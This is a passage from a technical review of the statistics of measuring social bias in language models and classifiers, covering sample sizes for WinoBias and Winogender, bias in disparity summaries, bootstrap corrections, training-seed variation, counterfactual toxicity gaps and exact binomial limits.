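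Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced a similar test, Winogender, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, which has the same main title as the WinoBias paper. They wrote 720 sentences about 60 occupations, each pairing a worker with another person, such as a paramedic with a passenger. When crowdworkers checked the sentences, the majority chose the intended answer for 718 of them. Changing the pronoun from male to female changed the answer of a rule-based system in 68% of cases, a statistical system in 28% and a neural one in 13%.

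For each occupation, Rudinger and colleagues calculated how much more often a system linked the occupation to female pronouns than to male ones. The correlation between this score and the actual share of women in the occupation was 0.55 for the rule-based system and 0.31 for the other two. With 60 occupations, Fisher's interval around 0.31 runs from 0.06 to 0.52. The scores are also coarse because each occupation has only four sentences per gender.

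Researchers still use WinoBias to test large language models. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added mistakes typical of language learners to its sentences. At an error level of 30%, models lost 3.5 to 5.8 points of accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences and 8.7 to 11.3 on anti-stereotypical ones. The loss was around 5 points larger on anti-stereotypical sentences, so the dataset needs to be large enough to detect a gap of that size.

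### Ethayarajh's Bernstein interval

In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) argued that it is not. The method starts with a cost function c, which assigns a penalty to each prediction. For accuracy, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The disparity between groups A and B is the difference in their average costs:

δ = E[c | A] − E[c | B]

Other cost functions give other parity gaps. Charging 1 for every rejection, for example, gives the gap in selection rates.

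Each example then gets its own estimate of the disparity:

δᵢ = cᵢfᵢ / P(group of example i)

Here fᵢ is +1 for group A and −1 for group B. Let A be the anti-stereotypical sentences and B the pro-stereotypical ones, with half the sentences in each. A wrong answer counts as +2 in A and −2 in B, and a right answer counts as 0. If each group has two sentences and a system gets both A sentences and one B sentence wrong, the values are +2, +2, −2 and 0. Their average is 0.5, which is the difference between the error rates of 100% in A and 50% in B.

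Once the gap is an average of independent values, Bernstein's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from the truth:

P(|observed gap − true gap| > t) ≤ 2 exp[−nt² / (2σ² + 2Ct/3γ)]

In this formula, n is the number of examples, σ² the variance of the values, C the maximum cost and γ the share of examples in the smaller group. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the half-width of a 95% interval. The bound holds for any sample size, while the textbook interval relies on a normal approximation that can fail in small samples.

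To find how many examples a 5-point gap needs, set t to 0.05 and solve for n instead:

n > ln(40) × (2σ² + 2Ct/3γ) / t²

Ethayarajh used C = 1, γ = 0.5 and σ² = 4:

n > 3.689 × (8 + 0.067) / 0.0025 ≈ 11,903

This sample size is 3.8 times that of WinoBias, which has 3,160 sentences. With 3,160 sentences, the smallest gap whose confidence interval would exclude zero is about 9.75 points. Ethayarajh concluded that the available bias datasets could establish only the most egregious biases.

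### How many examples a 5-point gap really needs

The result depends heavily on σ² = 4, the largest variance possible for values between −2 and +2. The variance is that large only if every value is −2 or +2, which means the system gets every sentence wrong. If a system is wrong half the time, half the values are zero and the variance is about 2.

The variance is lower still for a benchmark with fixed group sizes, because it is no longer random which group each sentence belongs to. Values in A are then 0 or +2 and values in B are 0 or −2, so the variance within each group is at most 1. With σ² = 1, the same formula gives

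n > 3.689 × (2 + 0.067) / 0.0025 ≈ 3,050

WinoBias is just large enough by this calculation, which still makes no assumption about the error rate.

Bernstein intervals are also wider than necessary. Ethayarajh tested them on a dataset with known gaps between genres of text, and the 95% intervals contained the true gap every time instead of about 95% of the time, even with samples of 100.

A normal approximation gives narrower intervals and is reasonable with hundreds of examples per group. For two groups of n/2 with error rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is

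SE = √(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

An observed 5-point gap excludes zero when 1.96/√n is below 0.05, which requires about 1,540 examples. But if the true gap is 5 points, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. A study of 1,540 examples therefore has a power of only 50%, power being the probability of a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires

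n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 3,140

| Calculation for a 5-point gap | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Bernstein bound, variance of 4 | 11,903 |
| Bernstein bound, fixed equal groups | 3,050 |
| Normal approximation, observed gap excludes zero | 1,540 |
| Normal approximation, 80% power | 3,140 |
| Normal approximation, 80% power, accuracies of 95% and 90% | 860 |

If its sentences were independent, WinoBias would therefore have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and a higher chance for accurate models. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many examples.

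Comparing matched sentences can reduce the required sample size. Each WinoBias sentence has a matching version with the other pronoun, and pairs where the system gets both right or both wrong don't contribute to the gap. Suppose a system gets only the pro-stereotypical sentence right in 10% of pairs and only the anti-stereotypical one in 5%. About 470 pairs, or 940 sentences, are enough to detect this 5-point gap with 80% power.

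*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports similar figures for an audit of language models. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a strict correction for testing many possible biases, the audit could detect gaps of 4 to 5 points with 80% power. It found 52 biases, but the 95% intervals for 17 of them included zero. The intervals were probably too wide, because they came from the Agresti-Caffo method, which is designed for two independent groups and ignores the pairing.

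### Why 3,160 sentences count as fewer

These calculations treat every sentence as independent, but WinoBias has an average of 79 sentences for each of its 40 occupations. A system that strongly associates secretaries with women will make similar mistakes in most sentences about secretaries, so one more such sentence adds little information.

Suppose the gap varies between occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 40 occupations, the standard error of the average gap would be 20/√40 = 3.2 points, even with unlimited sentences about each occupation. The 95% interval would extend about 6 points either side, so it would include zero if the observed gap were 5 points. Detecting a true gap of 5 points with 80% power would take about 125 occupations, however many sentences each one had.

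This limit applies to claims about occupations in general. Someone interested only in these 40 doesn't need to allow for the choice of occupations. But all the sentences follow two templates, which is still a problem. Selvam and colleagues found that rewording Winogender could change which of two models looked less biased.

Correlated scores can carry much less information than the same number of independent ones. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence language models' judgments, counts 8,387 scores as equivalent to 870 independent ones because scores for the same model or test item were correlated.

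Ignoring such correlations produces false alarms. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, using chest X-rays, where many patients have several images. They shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated images as independent still found a significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time. When they resampled patients, keeping each patient's images together, this fell to 5.2%, close to the intended 5%. The equivalent for WinoBias is to resample whole occupations.

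### Why summaries of many groups overstate disparity

WinoBias compares two conditions, but an audit may compare dozens of groups and summarise their differences in one number, such as the gap between the best and worst group. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common summaries are too high on average. This is a statistical bias, and it follows from Jensen's inequality. For any convex function g, meaning one whose graph never curves downwards,

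E[g(Y)] ≥ g(E[Y])

The absolute value is convex. If two groups have the same true accuracy and the observed difference is equally likely to be +4 or −4 points, the signed gap averages 0 but the absolute gap averages 4. In general,

E|Y₁ − Y₂| ≥ |μ₁ − μ₂|

where Y is an observed rate and μ the true one. The maximum is convex too, so the best observed rate is on average at least as high as the best true rate. The worst observed rate is on average at least as low as the worst true rate, for the same reason. The gap between them is therefore too wide.

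The size of the error has a simple formula for the variance between K groups:

E[Var(Y)] = Var(μ) + (1/K) Σσₖ²

Here σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate. The observed variance is the true variance plus the average sampling variance.

Suppose ten groups each have 50 people and a true accuracy of 80%. The true variance between groups is zero, but each group's sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The expected variance between the groups' observed accuracies is therefore also 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 points. On average, the best group will appear about 17 points more accurate than the worst.

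Dividing the same people into more groups makes the error larger. Lum and colleagues describe a company that checks a spam filter across 15 age groups and 40 languages. With 5,000 people, equal group sizes and 80% accuracy in every group, the spurious standard deviation between groups is about 2.2 points for age and 3.6 for language. The company could wrongly conclude that language is the more serious problem.

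The obvious correction is to subtract the estimated sampling variance from the observed variance. If the ten groups had an observed variance of 0.0050, subtracting 0.0032 would leave 0.0018, and the standard deviation would fall from 7.1 to 4.2 points. Lum and colleagues follow the common practice of setting negative results to zero, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average when the true variance is near zero.

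### Bootstrap intervals and the double-corrected estimator

An ordinary bootstrap, which here resamples people within each group, has poor coverage because it adds a second round of noise. In the example, chance already gives the observed rates a variance of 0.0032. Resampling adds almost as much again, so the average variance in the bootstrap samples is about 0.0063. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.0 points, although the true standard deviation is zero.

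Subtracting the usual sampling variance from each bootstrap sample removes only about half of this. The double-corrected estimator removes both parts. For each group it subtracts

2Y*(1 − Y*) / n − Y*(1 − Y*) / n²

where Y* is the rate in the bootstrap sample and n the group size. The first term covers the original sampling and the resampling. The much smaller second term is needed because the observed Y(1 − Y), which determines the noise from resampling, is slightly below its true value on average.

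Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and recorded how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, all 80% accurate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, all 80% accurate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, accuracy from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
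| Unequal sizes, accuracy from 10% to 90% | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Without a correction, the interval practically never includes zero, because the groups in a bootstrap sample almost never have identical rates. An auditor who used it would find a "significant" disparity in nearly every fair model. The simulation is a hard case because it has many small groups, 100 of about 50 people each.

The correction also changed a result on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult data, census records from 1994, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals for the true positive rate indicated clear disparities by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were very small, such as people over 85, who made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Only the high earners among them count towards the true positive rate.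 The data were too sparse to establish either a disparity or equality.

### Small groups in recent audits

Combining attributes such as race, gender and age quickly makes groups small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 12 nationalities, nine ethnic backgrounds and four other attributes yield 2,592 groups.

They suggest asking whether a model is good enough for each group, instead of equally good for all, and compare two ways to assign the burden of proof. Suppose the required accuracy is 70%, and a model is 75% accurate for a group of 50 people. Their one-sided confidence limits for the true accuracy are 65% (lower) and 85% (upper). An "optimist" assumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and passes it because the upper limit is above 70%. A "pessimist" requires proof that the model is good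 enough, and fails it because the lower limit is below 70%.

The choice of rule affects developers' incentives to collect data. With 5,000 people and the same observed accuracy, the limits would be 74% and 76%, and the model would now pass the pessimist's test. That test therefore gives a developer with a good model a reason to collect more data. Under the optimist's rule, a developer can benefit from having too little data to show that a model is poor.

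Some groups are too small for a test to detect discrimination, even if every member is rejected. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum group size for selection rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the difference becomes significant. At that rate, 35 rejections in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues use a normal approximation when the group and the remaining applicants each include at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval, which works for small samples but requires a prior.

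Testing every group also risks false positives. With 40 groups and no true differences, two would cross the 5% threshold by chance on average. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) provides software that corrects for the number of tests. It compares each group with people who differ on every attribute that defines the group. This requires far fewer tests than comparing all pairs of groups, but it leaves some people out of each comparison. For example, young women are compared with older men, but not with older women or young men.

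Another option is to test the gap between the best and worst groups directly, accounting for the positive gap that chance alone produces. *PowerBench* (2026) does this for language models that refuse some requests more often in one language than in another, shuffling the verdicts among eight languages to find the range of gaps expected by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues resample patients and subtract each group's original rate from its resampled rate, which leaves only the random variation.

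They applied this to 117 chest X-ray models at one hospital. The median gap in false positive rates between racial groups was 11.8 points, compared with 3.8 expected by chance, and the gap was significant in 107 models. For the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks images with a disease above those without, the median gap was 0.060, compared with 0.046 expected by chance. No model had a significant AUROC gap. But a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant even before correcting for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

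Estimates for small groups can also use data from related groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates a rate for older Black women, for example, partly from patterns across age, race and gender. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than standard ones without losing coverage. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 56% more data, but many of the paper's intervals for false negative rates were still too wide to be conclusive.

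### Variation between training runs

All the intervals so far describe one trained model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times on the same text, changing only the random seed, to measure how much bias varies between runs. For each run, they trained five pronoun resolution systems and scored them on Winogender. Average accuracy was 62.6% and varied little. The bias score, the correlation between a system's gender preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

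A developer who got the run with a score of 0.1 might conclude that BERT has little gender bias, while one who got the 0.7 run would conclude the opposite. Part of the range comes from training the pronoun systems, but Sellam and colleagues attribute much of it to BERT's original training run.

Their multi-bootstrap accounts for the choice of both training runs and test examples. It draws 25 runs and 60 occupations with replacement, recomputes the average bias score, and repeats this 1,000 times. Within each run, it averages the results from the five pronoun systems. When two methods start from the same trained models, it compares them using the same draws, so variation common to both cancels out.

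They used it to test counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on text with randomly swapped gender pronouns. Briefly training each existing model further in this way lowered the average bias score from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001. Training from scratch on the modified text lowered it to 0.192, but the evidence for this additional improvement depended on what they resampled. The standard errors below are approximated from the published p-values.

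| Resampled | Further change in bias score | One-sided p-value | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | −0.070 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 | 0.057 |

Resampling only the training runs makes the improvement look convincing, but that result applies only to these 60 occupations. The improvement could easily be due to chance once we also account for variation between occupations.

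A single run of each method would reveal little about the difference between them. The standard error is 0.027 with 25 runs per method, but would be about 0.14 with one run each. The 95% interval would then extend 0.27 either side, four times the difference between the two methods, before allowing for the choice of occupations.

*PolyPythias* (2025) later extended this to models that predict the next word, with fifty training runs across several model sizes. Accuracy was again mostly consistent between runs of the same size. Fine-tuning adds variation too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models three times on the same data and measured cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning rather than social biases. Some scores were near zero in one run and much higher in another, although averages over the runs were more stable.

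*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measures bias at 40 points during the training of ten Pythia models that differ only in their random seed. It also compares models trained on 25 different mixtures of data, with one seed for each mixture, so a difference between two mixtures could come from the data or the seed. The ten Pythia runs give some idea of how large the seed's effect might be.

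## Counterfactual gaps in toxicity and sentiment

A counterfactual gap, unlike WinoBias, needs no correct answers, so researchers can use it on tasks that have none, such as continuing a sentence freely. They write a prompt that names a group, swap the group term, score both outputs in the same way, and average the differences over many prompts. The result depends heavily on which swaps they include and on whether they take the absolute value of each difference before averaging.

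### One sentence with five identity terms

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, introduced the counterfactual token fairness gap for classifiers that predict whether a comment is toxic. For a comment x, the gap is the average absolute change in the predicted probability of toxicity, f, over all versions x′ that contain a different identity term:

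gap(x) = mean over x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

The gap for a dataset is the average gap over all comments with an identity term. The table shows how their baseline classifier scored "Some people are ___" with each of five terms in the blank. The last column gives the result of applying the formula to these scores.

| Term | Predicted probability of toxicity | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.39 |
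| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.42 |

For "gay", the four differences are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, which average 0.78. The gap doesn't show which scores are wrong. "Straight" has a larger gap than "Muslim", although its score of 0.02 is sensible for a harmless sentence and the 0.46 for "Muslim" is far too high. The gap also depends on which terms the test comments contain. The same classifier would have a gap of 0.78 on a test set that mentioned only gay people and 0.35 on one that mentioned only Jewish people.

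A classifier can have no gap between groups and still misclassify sentences about all of them. Blindness, a method Garg and colleagues tested, replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. The four listed terms in the table then all scored 0.61, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would flag both "Some people are straight" and "Some people are gay". "Christian", which was not on the list, scored 0.16.

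On short, non-toxic forum comments, blindness reduced the gap from 0.140 to zero for the 35 listed terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.090 for unlisted terms. A second method, which penalises differences between the paired scores during training, reduced the gap to 0.002 for listed terms and 0.076 for unlisted ones. A developer who tested only the terms used in training would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement. The figures are averages over ten training runs, and the paper reports them without intervals.

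### Swaps that should change the answer

A good classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected most of these pairs to come from toxic comments, which often attack a particular group, so they focused on the gap for non-toxic comments.

Forcing the scores together can make a classifier miss toxic comments when the pair is asymmetric. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and one of the paper's authors judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. It caught 20 that the baseline had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

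Even when every swap is valid, one average can hide opposite changes. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, trained a Dutch classifier on extra comments with swapped group terms, created by four methods. The average gap fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16. The gap fell from 0.36 to almost zero on harmless phrases such as "hug [group]", but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic phrases such as "destroy [group]". The new classifiers had therefore become less consistent at recognising abuse.

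For longer answers, someone has to judge whether a difference is justified. In 2025, *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* asked language models paired questions about patients from different groups. Graders judged that 91% of the paired answers should not differ (95% interval 88% to 94%). They found bias at a pooled rate of 26% (20% to 31%), but the rate varied significantly between graders, so different graders might have produced a noticeably different figure from the same answers.

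### Ungrammatical and implausible swaps

A simple word swap can produce a sentence that nobody would write. Dutch adjectives change their endings to match the noun, and Bauer and colleagues found that some of their swaps left the wrong ending. One method turned *iemand zwart maken*, an idiom for discrediting someone that literally means "to make someone black", into the meaningless *iemand wit maken*. If a classifier's score changes after such a swap, the strange wording may be the cause.

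In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) compared four ways to remove references to Islam from 200 non-toxic comments. Ablation deletes the words on a list, and substitution replaces them with Christian equivalents. Polyjuice, an earlier program, generates variations of a sentence. The fourth method gives the language model LaMDA instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". Fryer and colleagues rated a rewritten comment, or counterfactual, as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label and kept roughly the same meaning. They measured how the score from Perspective, a widely used online service for detecting toxic comments, changed between each original comment and its good counterfactuals.

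| Method | Counterfactuals rated | Good | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 200 | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Substitution | 200 | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 10.5% | Too few to analyse |
| LaMDA | 191 | 62.3% | −0.15 |

Substitution did best here, but only about as well as LaMDA on comments about Judaism, transgender people and sexual orientation. For comments about transgender people, substitution succeeded 35% of the time and LaMDA 36%. One reason for substitution's low rate is that people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless the subject is transgender athletes, so the swapped comment still refers to the original topic. The comparison is rough because Fryer and colleagues tried substitution on only 20 comments per topic, so the 95% interval around 35% is about ±21 points.

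The toxicity scores fell about twice as far with LaMDA as with substitution. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective may score all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, which swapping one religion for another would not reveal. However, each average covers only the comments that the method handled well. For ablation, those are the easiest third, where deleting a word leaves a fluent sentence. A fairer comparison would use the same comments for every method.

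A sentence can also be grammatical but unusual. American writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely write "White president". In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial adjectives into template sentences and had models classify the sentiment. Most of the fine-tuned models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones significantly more often when they described White people. The paper attributes this to the rarity of such phrases in the training text, although it did not test this directly. The 95% intervals come from five training runs per model, so they include the randomness of fine-tuning. But every run used the same odd phrases, so the intervals could be narrow even if the phrasing caused the whole gap.

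Some newer benchmarks use more natural prompts. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) presents CAB, a set of realistic open-ended questions that a program generates and people check. According to the paper, existing tests often treat an answer that points out a possible bias as biased itself.

### Comparing whole distributions of sentiment

A toxicity classifier gives a comment one score, but a language model can continue the same prompt in many ways. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) therefore compare two sets of continuations in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. In one example, GPT-2 wrote 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we…" and 1,000 of the same sentence with "an accountant" in place of "a baker". Google's sentiment service scored each continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The continuations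 about bakers tended to be more positive, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13.

If each set of scores is pictured as a pile of sand spread along a line from 0 to 1, this distance is how far the grains must move, on average, to turn one pile into the other by the shortest route. For two sets of equal size, it is the average absolute difference between scores of the same rank. If three continuations about bakers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and three about accountants score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, the distance is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2.

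There is an equivalent definition in terms of parity gaps. Suppose a developer counts a continuation as positive if its score S is above some threshold τ. The distance is the absolute gap in the share of positive continuations, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

W₁ = average over τ of |P(S_baker > τ) − P(S_accountant > τ)|

A distance of 0.13 means this gap is 13 percentage points on average. The distance can be above zero even when the mean scores are equal. For example, if every continuation about one job scored 0.5, while half of those about the other scored 0.1 and half 0.9, the distance would be 0.4. The distance is never negative, so it doesn't show which job gets the more positive text.

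Huang and colleagues use ten templates, with 1,000 continuations for every term in each template, and combine the distances in two ways. For the individual fairness score, they measure the distance between every pair of terms within the same template (406 pairs per template for 29 occupations) and average all the distances. For the group fairness score, they pool all the continuations for a group and measure the distance between that group's scores and the scores of all groups combined.

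Pooling templates lets opposite differences cancel. If bakers get more positive text in one template and accountants in another, the individual score will be high but the group score could be near zero. The two scores also use different scales. With two groups of equal size, each makes up half of the combined set, so the group score is half the distance between the groups.

A model can reduce the Wasserstein distance by ignoring the group term. In one experiment, the strongest version of a debiasing method cut the share of continuations relevant to the prompt from 17.9% to 5.9%. The distance is therefore more informative alongside a measure of relevance.

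### The noise floor of an absolute gap

If a model treats two groups identically, random sampling will still produce somewhat different continuations for them. Suppose both versions of a prompt lead to toxic text 10% of the time, and a researcher generates 25 continuations of each. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

SE = √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 25) ≈ 0.085

The signed difference averages zero. If the differences are roughly normal, the absolute difference averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the standard error, or 6.8 points. (An exact binomial calculation gives 6.6.) This is the noise floor, and it falls only with the square root of the number of continuations:

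| Continuations per version | Average absolute gap with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 25 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points |

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the average absolute gap produced by random variation in the sampled continuations. With 1,000 prompts and 25 continuations per version, the 95% interval around that average would extend only about 0.3 points on either side. An audit could therefore report a gap of nearly 7 points, with a narrow interval far from zero, for a model with no difference between the groups.

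Sampling noise also keeps Wasserstein distances above zero. If sentiment scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two sets of 1,000 from the same distribution will be about 0.014 apart on average, so the 0.13 for bakers and accountants is far more than noise. With 50 per set, the average rises to about 0.06. Huang and colleagues used sets of this size when people rated the text, and debiasing reduced the distance between designers and accountants from 0.333 to 0.056, which is about what chance alone would produce.

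Researchers can estimate the floor within one group, most simply by generating a second batch of 25 continuations from the same prompt and calculating the gap between the two batches. But subtracting this floor from the gap between groups doesn't give the true difference. If the true toxicity rates are 10% and 15%, the average absolute gap is about 8.5 points between groups and 7.4 within them, so the subtraction gives 1.1 points instead of 5.

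Subtraction does work for squared gaps, as it does for the variances that Lum and colleagues corrected. In this example, the average squared gap is 112 between groups and 87 within groups. The difference is 25, and its square root is the true gap of 5 points.

### Same-group swaps and paraphrases

A second batch from the same prompt measures only the randomness of sampling. Changing a group term also changes the wording, and even harmless changes of wording affect model outputs. A swap within the same group includes this effect. For example, a researcher can replace "Jake" with "Scott" and compare the change in output with the change from replacing "Jake" with a woman's name.

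Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases for the same purpose in *Compared to What?*. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to answer 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±3.2 if the two rates are treated as independent. Most of the changes after the gender swap therefore reflect general sensitivity to wording, although gender could account for two or three points.

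A paraphrase used as a baseline should change about as much text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, the share of altered answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore give too high a baseline for a swap that changes only a few pronouns.

They also repeated an earlier study of Llama models that had found effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect was larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Only two of those 14 effects were also significantly larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase. In the main analysis, 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for adding expressive words such as "really" to the smaller model's prompts. With only 100 patient descriptions and a strict correction for multiple tests,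 the study could easily have missed modest effects. Its method does detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers.

### When signed and absolute gaps disagree

Paraphrasing raises some scores and lowers others, while a social bias may shift most scores slightly in the same direction. An absolute measure can miss such a bias because it ignores direction and each shift is small compared with the noise. Yang and colleagues show this with Qwen3-32B, which classified each of 4,472 biographies as a professor's or a nurse's. Swapping the gender changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

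They then calculated a signed effect on the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds by about 0.49 (p far below 10⁻²⁰), which multiplies the odds by about 0.61. The answer rarely changed because the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so most were too far from the decision threshold for a shift of 0.49 to change the answer. In a harder task with more borderline cases, the same shift would change more decisions.

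A model can look fair by its average signed gap even when the group term strongly affects its output. Suppose its text is 10 points more toxic for women in half the prompts and 10 points more toxic for men in the other half. Without noise, the average signed gap is zero and the average absolute gap is 10 points. Reporting the signed gap along with an absolute gap corrected for noise distinguishes a consistent preference from differences that vary between prompts.

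### Toxicity as a measuring instrument

The best-known test of toxicity in generated text is *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman et al. (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web and used the first half of each as a prompt. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. They also reported the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum was 0.51 and the share was 48%.

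Both numbers rise with the number of continuations, because every extra one is another chance of a high score. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. For most of the models tested, it exceeded 0.9 by 1,000 texts. Gaps between groups also depend on this choice. Suppose 1% of continuations are toxic for one group and 2% for another:

| Continuations per prompt | At least one toxic, first group | At least one toxic, second group | Gap |
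|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 25 | 22.2% | 39.7% | 17.4 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23.3 points |
| 400 | 98.2% | 100.0% | 1.8 points |

As the number of samples increases, the gap first grows and then almost disappears, although the model has not changed. The share of all continuations that are toxic doesn't have this problem, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of samples.

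The number of samples may also have affected a comparison in the original paper. The detoxification method PPLM appeared best, with at least one toxic continuation for 17% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 23% for further training on non-toxic text. But PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt for it. If the 17% is based on those 10, and every prompt has the same risk, 25 continuations would raise it to 37%. The increase would be smaller if a few prompts produce most of the toxic text, so the ranking of the two methods is unclear.

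Other details of the set-up also matter. *GLaM* (2021) allowed up to 100 tokens per continuation, compared with 20 in the original test, and scored an empty reply as 0. A model that gave more empty replies for one group would then look less toxic towards that group, even if those replies made it less useful to them.

The scorer is a model with errors of its own. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 texts written by GPT-2, they agreed with Perspective's labels 80% of the time. Random errors mostly add noise, but errors that differ by group create a false gap. Suppose 5% of continuations are truly toxic for both groups, and the scorer catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts about the first group and 8% of those about the second. The measured rates are then

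first group: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9%

second group: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 11.6%

The 5.7-point gap comes entirely from the scorer, and generating more text would not remove it. Researchers can correct for it by having people label a sample of texts for each group, but they then have to include the sampling uncertainty in the gap's confidence interval. With 200 harmless texts, the 95% interval around a false positive rate of 8% extends nearly 4 points on either side.

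Another check is to swap the group terms in the finished continuations and score them again. If the swap is valid, any change in the score comes from the scorer, since the language model wrote only one of the two versions. Huang and colleagues instead compared several sentiment scorers. One counted positive and negative words, so group terms could not affect its scores. Those scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.75 for Google's service and 0.79 for a BERT-based classifier. A gap that appears with all three is less likely to come from one scorer's bias.

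Perspective also changes over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old model outputs from HELM, a large public comparison of language models, and the toxicity ranking changed. Comparing scores from different years therefore requires rescoring all the texts together. *Whispering Experts* (2024) avoids the problem by using a fixed classifier, which makes the results reproducible, but the classifier's errors still affect them.

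### QuaCer-B and exact binomial limits

QuaCer-B, later renamed LLMCert-B, bounds how often a model gives biased answers to a defined set of prompts. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, start with prompts that differ only in the group they mention. They exclude questions where the group should affect the answer, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. In each draw, they put the same random prefix in front of every version, and a detector labels the model's set of answers as biased or unbiased. After 50 draws, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

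They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose all 50 results are unbiased. The textbook standard error is then zero, which would wrongly imply certainty. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is the probability p at which 50 unbiased results in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.93

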